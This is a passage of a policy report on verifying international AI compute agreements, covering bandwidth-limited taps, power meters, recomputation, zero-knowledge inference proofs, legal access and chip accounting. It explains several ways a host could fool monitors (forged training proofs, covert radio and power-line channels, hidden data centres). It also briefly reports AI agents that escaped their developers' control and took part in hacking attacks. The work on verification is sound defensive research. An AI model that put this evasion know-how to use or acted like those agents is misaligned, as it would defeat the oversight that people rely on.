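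A rough calculation shows how limiting the data that leaves each group of chips could slow training across groups without slowing service to customers. A group of 256 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, at 200 bytes per token, sends out about 0.8 gigabits a second, so a limit of 1 gigabit a second would let it serve customers at full speed. Training a model with a trillion weights across many groups, at two bytes per weight, would require each group to send about 2 terabytes at each step. Under the limit, each step would take 4.4 hours, and a run of 100,000 steps would take about 50 years.

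But the host can let each group train separately for hundreds of steps before combining the changes, although the model may not learn as well. If the host combined them every 500 steps, the 200 exchanges would take only 37 days in total, and compressing the data would shorten this further.

The parties could respond with a lower limit. If the data centre sent tokens without most of the packaging, at about 4 bytes each, 20 megabits a second would be enough for customers, and the 200 exchanges would take about five years. Loading a new 2-terabyte model through the same link would take nine days. A faster one-way link into each group would avoid that delay without speeding up the exchanges, because the groups would still have to send their changes out through the slow link.

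A limit on traffic between groups also doesn't restrict training within a group. At 40% of full speed, 256 H100s could train GPT-3 in about five weeks. In reinforcement learning, the chips may spend most of their time generating answers for the model to learn from, which requires relatively little communication. Bandwidth limits could make the largest conventional training runs impractical, but a host willing to redesign its training could adapt.

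### What power meters and timing tests can distinguish

A power meter on a server's power cable doesn't rely on the server's software, so the host can't change the reading by altering a driver. The meter can show that a chip is busy, but the case for using it to identify the type of work is much weaker.

Cankaya's draft cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, who gave an AI model readings of chips' power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature. The AI model used them to classify the chips' work as training or inference and to judge the size of the model they were running. This suggests that training and inference leave different patterns. But the demonstration combined several readings, and chips normally report their own utilisation, memory and clock speed, which a host can forge. It is therefore poor evidence about what a power meter alone could achieve, especially against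 a host trying to disguise its work.

The meter's location also matters, and meters are most useful close to chips that are supposed to be idle. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each draw 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. The host reports that 1,000 are idle but secretly uses 100 of those. The chips' total power rises from 6.4 to 6.46 megawatts, less than 1%, which ordinary variation in the work could easily hide. If the 100 chips have their own meter, its reading rises from 10 to 70 kilowatts.

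The host could defeat even a nearby meter by keeping every chip busy with pointless calculations, so that secret work would not noticeably change the reading. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the host to switch off idle chips.

Cankaya also considers an optional memory test like the one Monfared and colleagues tried on a single H100, but covering all the memory in a group of servers. The test would fill that memory with random data, which would also wipe anything hidden there. Filling the main memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours.

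In theory, timing could show which server holds the data. Reading it from a server's own main memory takes about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching it from a neighbouring server takes 1 or 2 microseconds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated locating data this way over a data centre network.

### Routes that bypass the taps

Taps are useless if the data can leave some other way. A chip's activity produces radio waves, sound and small changes in the current on the power line, and a host could use any of these to send a message. Someone could also carry a disk out of the building, which is one reason Cankaya wants the monitor to watch everyone who enters.

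Cankaya aims to limit these signals to less than a few kilobits a second, rather than block them completely, using filters, enclosures and jammers that add noise. Cankaya prioritizes radio and power lines because they can carry the most data. The jammers could use cheap, ordinary electronics. Suitable power filters are harder to get because manufacturers now make the best ones in small numbers and largely by hand.

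At one kilobit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take 16 seconds. The defences could therefore stop a host from sending out a secretly trained model but not a short research finding or the answer to a military question. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that closing it requires evidence that the chips had no spare capacity for secret work, which the monitor would have to get from compute accounting.

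### The state of the engineering in late 2026

In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described those working on this as a small group of engineers. Amodo Design has compared different kinds of tap, run a first test of memory wiping, and begun hiring more staff.

Taps are a mature product. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and telecommunications companies use taps for lawful surveillance. These examples show that taps can handle large volumes of data reliably, but neither involves a building owned by a hostile state.

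Several parts of the design don't exist yet. The most advanced active warden runs on a reprogrammable switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need one with its functions fixed in hardware. Nobody has worked out how to install the taps securely or supply them with power. Researchers also don't know exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. To estimate the cost of taps, Cankaya assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic from customers.

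Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese presidents into an emergency agreement to pause. In an interview in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he said the United States doesn't have the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. Cankaya's design is still unfinished, which supports his claim about the technology. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to develop verification technology faster, even though they aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm.

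More funding could produce a working gateway fairly quickly. Cankaya and colleagues think a useful demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the results. Specialists could then try to smuggle data past the gateway, which would give a first indication of how well the design resists a determined opponent. A test this small wouldn't show whether a government could guard hundreds of thousands of chips inside a rival's territory for years.

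## Can recomputation or a cryptographic proof show what a computation was?

Taps can record what entered and left a group of chips, but the monitor still has to establish that the declared job would have produced that output from that input. The most direct method is recomputation, which means rerunning all or part of the job and comparing the results. Rerunning one answer to a customer takes seconds, but a training run can occupy thousands of chips for months, so the monitor can practically rerun only pieces of it.

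### Rerunning part of a training run

Training consists of many small steps, each of which uses one batch of data to adjust the weights. The result of a step depends only on the state of the training before it, the batch, the settings and any random numbers. A host that has kept the right records can therefore repeat any stretch of the run without repeating what came before it. It needs:

- checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and of the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them;
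- the data, in the order in which the model saw it;
- the random seeds, which are the starting values from which a program generates its random numbers, so that the same seed always gives the same numbers;
- the code and settings, including the versions of the software that divides the arithmetic among the chips.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, and the host saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and gives the monitor a hash of each one when it is saved. Later the monitor picks steps 41,000 to 42,000 to check. The host loads the checkpoint for step 41,000, which must match its hash, and reruns the next 1,000 steps while the monitor watches. If the result matches the hash for step 42,000, the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that the weights of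 a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes. The weights for all 100 checkpoints would then take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large cluster, though storing the optimizer's running averages would take more space.

Rerunning five of the 100 stretches takes 5% of the original computing. If the host has falsified 20 stretches, the monitor has a 68% chance of picking at least one of them. If the host has falsified only one, the chance is 5%. One falsified stretch may be all the host needs, since it could have trained for 50,000 undeclared steps between two checkpoints and reported 1,000.

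### Forged training records

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called proof of learning, to settle who owned a model. A thief who copied the final weights would have no checkpoints from earlier in training. The verifier reran the steps that changed the weights most, and accepted small differences because chips don't reproduce their results exactly. Other researchers soon forged these proofs with less computation than training takes. They invented a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, then crafted data that made each step land close enough to the next checkpoint to pass the check.

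Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud extended the idea in 2023 to proof of training data, in which a developer shows which data produced a model. They added a way for the developer to commit to a random seed beforehand, so it couldn't search for one that suited a forgery. They also used the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen. If the developer used a batch between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should show a drop in error on that batch that it doesn't show on other data. This test takes far less computing than a rerun, so the monitor can apply it widely and save its reruns for suspicious stretches of training.

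In experiments, these methods caught every known attack from the proof-of-learning literature, but a state would not limit itself to published attacks. The test for recently seen data is also better at confirming that the model was trained on the declared data than at detecting a small amount of undeclared data mixed in.

### Why the same job can give different numbers

The 2021 forgers exploited the tolerance for small rounding differences. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

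An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result because of rounding. That order depends on the type of chip, the software version and even how many other requests the chip is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then follows from different text. In training, the differences build up because each step starts from the slightly different weights that the previous step produced.

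One solution is to accept any result within a tolerance band. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this for inference by saving a compact summary of the model's internal numbers, which a verifier compares with its own rerun. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the numbers themselves would need. In the paper's tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the verifier used a different type of chip. Substituting a cheaper model changes the numbers a good deal, but a host trying to smuggle out data can make changes small enough to stay inside the band.

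The alternative is to make the chips add in the same order every time, so that a rerun matches to the last digit and the monitor can compare hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Some operations slow down much more. Calculating the weight changes for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, takes 23% to 82% longer in fixed order, with the largest slowdowns on long texts. When several chips in a server share the work of one layer, fixed-order settings can cut the speed at which they exchange data by 64% to 89%. The fixed order also differs between types of chip, so the monitor needs the same type of chip as the host.

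Faulty hardware can make even an exact rerun give a different result. Chips in large data centres produce a wrong result without reporting an error about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain about 100 to 1,000 such errors. The host could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of them, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell the difference.

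### Limiting what a rerun leaves unexplained

If the reruns can't be exact, the monitor can still estimate how much information the mismatches could carry. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes this approach. The host isolates its computers so that all their traffic passes through the monitor's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The monitor occasionally picks an output at random, and the host must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for results from undeclared work.

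A language model normally chooses its tokens partly at random, but rerunning it with the same random seed produces the same choices, except when a difference in rounding occasionally changes one.

A rough calculation shows the scale. In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. If the rerun gives a probability of 0.99 to each token that the host sent, then each token leaves

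−log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0145 bits

unexplained. Over a billion tokens this comes to 14.5 million bits, or about 1.8 megabytes.

That figure is too low for a rerun that is right only 99% of the time. Each unexpected token carries at least −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits, which raises the average to about 0.08 bits per token and the total to 10 megabytes. The monitor would have to allow for the larger total, or honest hosts would fail the check.

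The 200,000 chips in Cankaya and colleagues' example would produce a billion tokens in 2.5 seconds, so even a leak of ten megabytes per billion tokens, which is tiny beside a large model, would add up quickly. At that rate, or 0.08 bits per token, the leak would be almost as fast as in their example. Even at 0.0145 bits per token, a one-terabyte model could get out in 16 days. To make the theft take a year, the parties would have to reduce the unexplained information to about 0.0006 bits per token, which requires almost perfect reruns.

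The host also has to keep its model and its customers' data confidential during a check. The proposal offers three ways to do this:

- The host reruns the job on its own computers inside an enclosure that the monitor controls. The secrets stay on equipment the host trusts, and the monitor can watch for outside help.
- The monitor reruns the job on its own computers inside an enclosure that the host controls. The monitor trusts the calculation, and the host decides what may leave the room.
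- The host supplies a zero-knowledge proof, so the monitor doesn't have to rerun anything.

Both kinds of enclosure bring back the problem of guarding equipment on the host's site. The proposal describes possible attacks and a plan for a prototype, but it does not describe any test of a prototype.

### How a proof can replace a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed model turns a given input into a given output, without revealing the model's weights. Physicists have applied the same idea to comparing warheads. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

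Most of the computation in an AI model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the rows of matrix *A* are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of *B* are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The host claims that their product, *C*, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The monitor picks two random numbers, say (1, 2). It multiplies *B* by them to get (17, 23), and then *A* by that result to get (63, 143). Multiplying *C* by (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the host had changed the 43 to 44, multiplying *C* would have given (63, 144), and the claim would have failed.

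This check saves no work with such small matrices, but with 16,384 rows and columns it needs about 800 million multiplications, while calculating the product the ordinary way needs 4.4 trillion. A few choices of random numbers will let a false product pass, so the monitor draws the numbers from a very large range.

Practical proof systems apply more elaborate checks of this type to the whole computation. The host commits to the weights and all the intermediate results, then answers random challenges about them, mixing in random numbers to hide the weights. A hash of the commitments can supply the challenges, because the host can't predict the hash before fixing the commitments. This lets the host prepare the proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

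Rounding can make an honest host fail the shortcut, because multiplying *A* by the result from *B* involves different additions from multiplying *C* directly and can give a slightly different answer. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers. They also work with remainders after division by a large prime number, which creates a risk that a host could substitute one number for another with the same remainder. If the divisor were 33, for instance, 14 and 47 would be interchangeable. To exclude this risk, as Solberg (2026) does in *Sable*, the designer has to show that no number in the computation can grow large enough to allow such a substitution.

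### FlashProve's proofs of single replies

Proving which model gave a reply seems to be the use closest to practice. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research workshop, describes this as achievable with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could confirm that the model a company serves is the one that outside evaluators tested. The company could also detect tampering with the model by an insider.

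On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that its staff built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion, for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these results:

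| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times as much, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

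These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they suggest very fast progress. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

An overhead of 72 times rules out proving every reply, but a monitor might need proofs for only a small sample. Proving a random 0.1% of requests would take about 7% as much GPU time as processing all the requests, or 9% at the heaviest load. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace full proofs with lighter checks based on sampling, which avoid that overhead but give up some certainty.

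#### The limits of whole-number arithmetic

FlashProve proves what a whole-number version of the model would do if it always chose the most likely token. Commercial services usually run models with rounded decimals and choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in the researchers' test, none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version's preferred tokens at every position.

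Solberg cites FlashProve's finding that the two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. A company would therefore have to either serve its customers the whole-number version or use a rule that tolerates some differences, which would weaken the proof's assurance.

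The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. By default, each proof checks a single token of the reply, although Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but the proof doesn't cover the fast checking program that people would normally use.

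Solberg's own system, Sable, covers a whole reply, including random choices made from a seed that the company didn't pick. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. But the model's whole-number version scored 8.3% higher than the original on a standard measure of error in predicting text. Two other models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

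*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tries to prove ordinary inference without converting the model. Its checks rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic and caught all 14 attempts at cheating in one test. But a full proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so it is too early to say whether the approach would work for large models.

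### Proving a training run

Training is much harder to prove than inference because the proof has to cover the calculation of every weight change. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself, but argue that a different design could avoid nearly all of this extra computation. They would prove small random samples of the run and check the chips' actual rounding instead of converting the model to whole numbers.

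Before training, the host commits to the architecture, the data and the starting weights. To connect these commitments to a working system, the monitor picks random examples from the data, and the host proves that it has performed one training step on them. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. Taps hash the traffic between servers, which makes it harder for the host to invent records of a run that never took place.

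When the monitor challenges a step, the host reruns it and proves that randomly chosen numbers match the hashes and follow from the declared arithmetic. The monitor samples 4,605 entries from each matrix. A host that has falsified 1% of a matrix's entries has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of escaping detection, but one that has falsified only 0.01% has a 63% chance. Each proof also updates a running total of the FLOP used, and the host can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds an agreed limit.

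Researchers have tested only parts of this design.

| Part | Evidence | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-order arithmetic | Test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s | 1.6% to 8.2% slower |
| Hashing intermediate results | Present method; better code might cost 0.5% to 1.5% | 1.6% to 3.3% slower |
| Total cost to the host for a $100 million run | Projection | $2 million to $10 million |
| Size of the combined proof | Projection | About 200 kilobytes |
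| Proving the weight changes of a full language model with its actual rounding | Nobody has done it | None |
| A version ready to deploy as a proof of concept | Projection | About 36 months |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and call the missing proof of weight changes the riskiest. They acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force them to redesign the protocol.

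They also expect checking to use a fraction of a percent of the training compute. Their figures support this if most challenges are small. They estimate that proving one full training step of a 405-billion-parameter model involves checking 2.6 × 10^13 equations. At the assumed million equations a second per chip, that takes about 7,200 chip-hours. Proving 300 full steps would take 2.2 million chip-hours, or 22% of a 10-million-chip-hour run, while proving a single layer in each step would take about 0.2%. But a host could swap in different weights by falsifying just one step, which 300 random checks would probably miss.

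The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or traffic between chips in the same server. Many of the most advanced models use at least one of these, so the first working version might not apply to the runs an agreement most needs to cover.

### Work outside the proof

A proof that a declared job ran correctly doesn't show that no other job ran. Suppose an agreement limits training to 10^25 FLOP, and the host proves that its run stopped just below the limit. The host can then copy the weights to another cluster and continue training there, and every proof for the declared run remains valid. To detect the additional training, the monitor has to account for all chip-hours or capture the results as they leave.

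A correct result also doesn't show how much computing the host used to produce it. Baker and colleagues describe several ways for a host to exaggerate this amount. It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or declare an inference job whose answers it can predict without running the full model. It could also submit code containing calculations that don't affect the result, and then skip them, which they think is the hardest trick to deal with. If such calculations make up half of the 900,000 chip-hours that a host declares for small experiments, skipping them frees 450,000 chip-hours for secret work, and a rerun of any experiment will still give the right answer.

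A proof made in September does not show that the host's chips did the work in March. The host could have used them for something else in March and computed the declared result later. To rule this out, the monitor needs evidence from March, such as a hash of the result or a reading from a power meter.

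## What can be verified when the developer or host state refuses access?

A monitor has a hash or power reading from an earlier date only if the host let it collect one at the time. A host that refuses may be a company resisting its own government or a state resisting another state. A government can fine a company, search its offices and take it to court. It can also order the company's electricity supplier, chip seller or cloud provider to produce their records. It has none of these powers over a foreign state, so there it has to rely on what it can observe from outside and what people are willing to tell it.

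### What the law can make a company hand over

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It first used this power later that month, when it sent two sets of requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

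Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about a finished AI product but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Act is stricter about the models themselves, and lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or denies access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

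If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and in extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

The Commission's powers are better suited to examining a model than a data centre. Providers have to document how much compute they used in training, and the Commission can demand that figure, but it is the provider's own calculation. Testing the finished model would show what it can do, but not whether the provider had trained another model on other chips. The threat of losing European customers also gives the Commission little leverage over a company that doesn't sell in Europe.

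California's SB 53 relies more on what companies choose to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach in which companies design and disclose their safety practices and public bodies check the claims. Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that amount in less than half an hour.

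The law's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and the state said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Outsiders can catch a missing publication more easily. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had promised, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Anyone could see that the documents were missing, but the Midas Project would have had much more trouble showing that a published assessment was false.

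New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and Illinois will also require audits from 2028. An auditor can compare a company's public claims with its internal records.

| Route | Who collects the evidence | What refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company answers questions; the Commission can then test the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and access to the EU market |
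| California's SB 53 | The company publishes documents and reports incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois's audits | An auditor, largely from the company's records | Nothing before 2028, when the duty begins |
| Subpoena | The company searches its own files | A lawsuit and court orders |
| Voluntary pledge | Evaluators whom the company admits | Bad publicity |

#### California's subpoena to OpenAI

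State prosecutors can also use laws that aren't about AI. Alabama's attorney general used the state's general code to order OpenAI to produce documents about the July attack (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

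California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports on the attack and engaged constructively with Bonta, and no court has tested the allegations.

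If they are true, a government with legal power over the company had learned little in six weeks that it couldn't have read online. A court may eventually force OpenAI to produce more. Destroying documents after a subpoena is a crime, so employees have a personal reason to refuse an order to do it. Subpoenas are therefore useful for establishing what happened in July, but much less useful for stopping a training run, which may finish before a judge rules.

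Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for new legislation that include continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Access that companies offer voluntarily

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company can back out without breaking the law.

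The pledges Anthropic and OpenAI made earlier that month went further. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised to match Amodei's proposal for evaluators with employee-level access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

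OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
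- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.

This work could reveal problems that no outsider would otherwise see. But none of the four assignments is to count OpenAI's chips or check how it divides its compute, so even a successful pilot would not verify the kind of disclosure that Dean and Larsen propose.

The terms are also narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx, who said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.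 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilots don't amount to employee-level access.

Contact with evaluators may also be risky for staff. By October OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators anything that isn't in the records.

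As of December 2026, OpenAI provides access only through limited pilots, including a six-week pilot with Transluce. Anthropic uses a paid evaluator with which it has an existing business relationship. No law requires either company to continue these arrangements.

### Buildings, power and heat

A government can observe another government's data centre by satellite, even though it can't subpoena it. Satellite pictures show construction, new power lines and cooling equipment. Thermal images may show whether the cooling is running, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. In open countries, building permits and power contracts add detail. An analyst can use this evidence to estimate how much power a site can draw, and therefore the largest number of chips it could run.

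Finding a site that the host has hidden is harder. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. It also warns that several sites of about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so monitors may have to watch even fairly small sites.

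The size of data centre a state could hide depends on its power supply, its disguise and the monitor's methods. For a rough calculation, suppose each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, and runs at 40% of full speed.

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 289 days | 7.9 years |
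| 5,000 | 7 megawatts | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips would use as much electricity as over 100,000 American homes. It would need a large substation and cooling plant, and would probably attract attention.

A site with 10,000 chips might go undetected. The racks could fit in a hall of about 1,000 square metres inside an old factory, and the site would use 14 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do. In a country that generates 1,000 gigawatts, roughly as much as China, that is about 0.001% of the supply. If the host cooled the chips with water from a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second, the river would warm by about 0.03°C. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so the same amount of computing becomes easier to hide each year.

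False alarms make the search harder still. Suppose a country has 5,000 industrial sites that use about this much power, and one of them is a secret data centre. If image analysis detects a data centre 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sites, it would flag about 50 ordinary sites, and each flagged site would have less than a 2% chance of being the data centre. Inspectors could check the flagged sites in person, but the host has refused inspections.

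### Counting chips from the factory

Tracking chips avoids some of these problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate, and that few companies make them.

The monitor would compare the supply of chips with the chips it can find:

unexplained chips = chips supplied − chips located − chips shown to be destroyed or exported

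Suppose sales records show that a country received a million chips, and the records are accurate to within 2%. Inspectors have counted 950,000, and the host has shown them 40,000 broken ones. That leaves 10,000 unexplained. But the sales records could be off by 20,000 chips in either direction, so the true number of unexplained chips could be anything from zero to 30,000. At the speed assumed above, 30,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days.

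Without inspectors, the monitor has only the sales figure, which still sets an upper limit on the country's total computing power if the sales records are complete. Smuggling can make them badly incomplete. Smugglers brought an estimated 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would need about 630 megawatts of power if they were all H100s. Analysts could estimate how many chips were smuggled, but the estimate didn't show where each one went.

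A state with its own chip factories doesn't need foreign sellers or smugglers, so outsiders have to estimate its production from the factories' equipment, materials and yield, which is the share of chips that work. If outsiders assume a yield of 40% and the true yield is 50%, the factories are producing 25% more working chips than estimated.

### Informants, defectors and spies

People who build or run a secret data centre may reveal it. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes need no complex technology and could start with little preparation, but that their effectiveness is unclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, says whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective.

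The chance that someone reports a secret project depends largely on how many people know about it. By the same formula as for sampling records, if 500 people each have an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. With 50 people, the chance is 22%. A host can reduce the number who know by telling most of the builders and electricians that they are working on an ordinary data centre. It may also need fewer researchers as AI agents take over more of their work.

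How the host treats informants affects how likely people are to report. The EU has set up a confidential tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An employee who uses it may fear losing their job, but someone who informs on a secret state project may risk prison and reprisals against relatives. A foreign government's offer of confidentiality would therefore be worth much less without a safe way to leave the country.

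Defectors have both helped and misled arms inspectors. After Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraq handed over many documents it had withheld from inspectors. A few years later, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the United States cited them in its case for the 2003 invasion. A monitor therefore needs to check a defector's account against other evidence, such as power use at the site or purchases of cooling equipment.

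Interviews depend more on the host. A government can require a company's staff to testify under oath, but a foreign state can keep its staff away from interviewers, or choose who is interviewed and have officials sit in. The monitor can still talk to people who have left the country, though their knowledge may be out of date.

Intelligence agencies don't need the host's permission to collect evidence, but Baker and colleagues note that other parties have difficulty verifying what an agency finds. An agency may lose access to further messages if it publishes one it intercepted, so keeping the message secret protects that access but requires allies to trust the agency's account.

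### Is outside evidence enough?

Observers can learn little about a data centre's work from outside, because training and serving customers can both keep its chips busy. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and used the difference to serve customers. Its data centre could still draw 140 megawatts, and a satellite image would look the same if the company had only pretended to make the cut.

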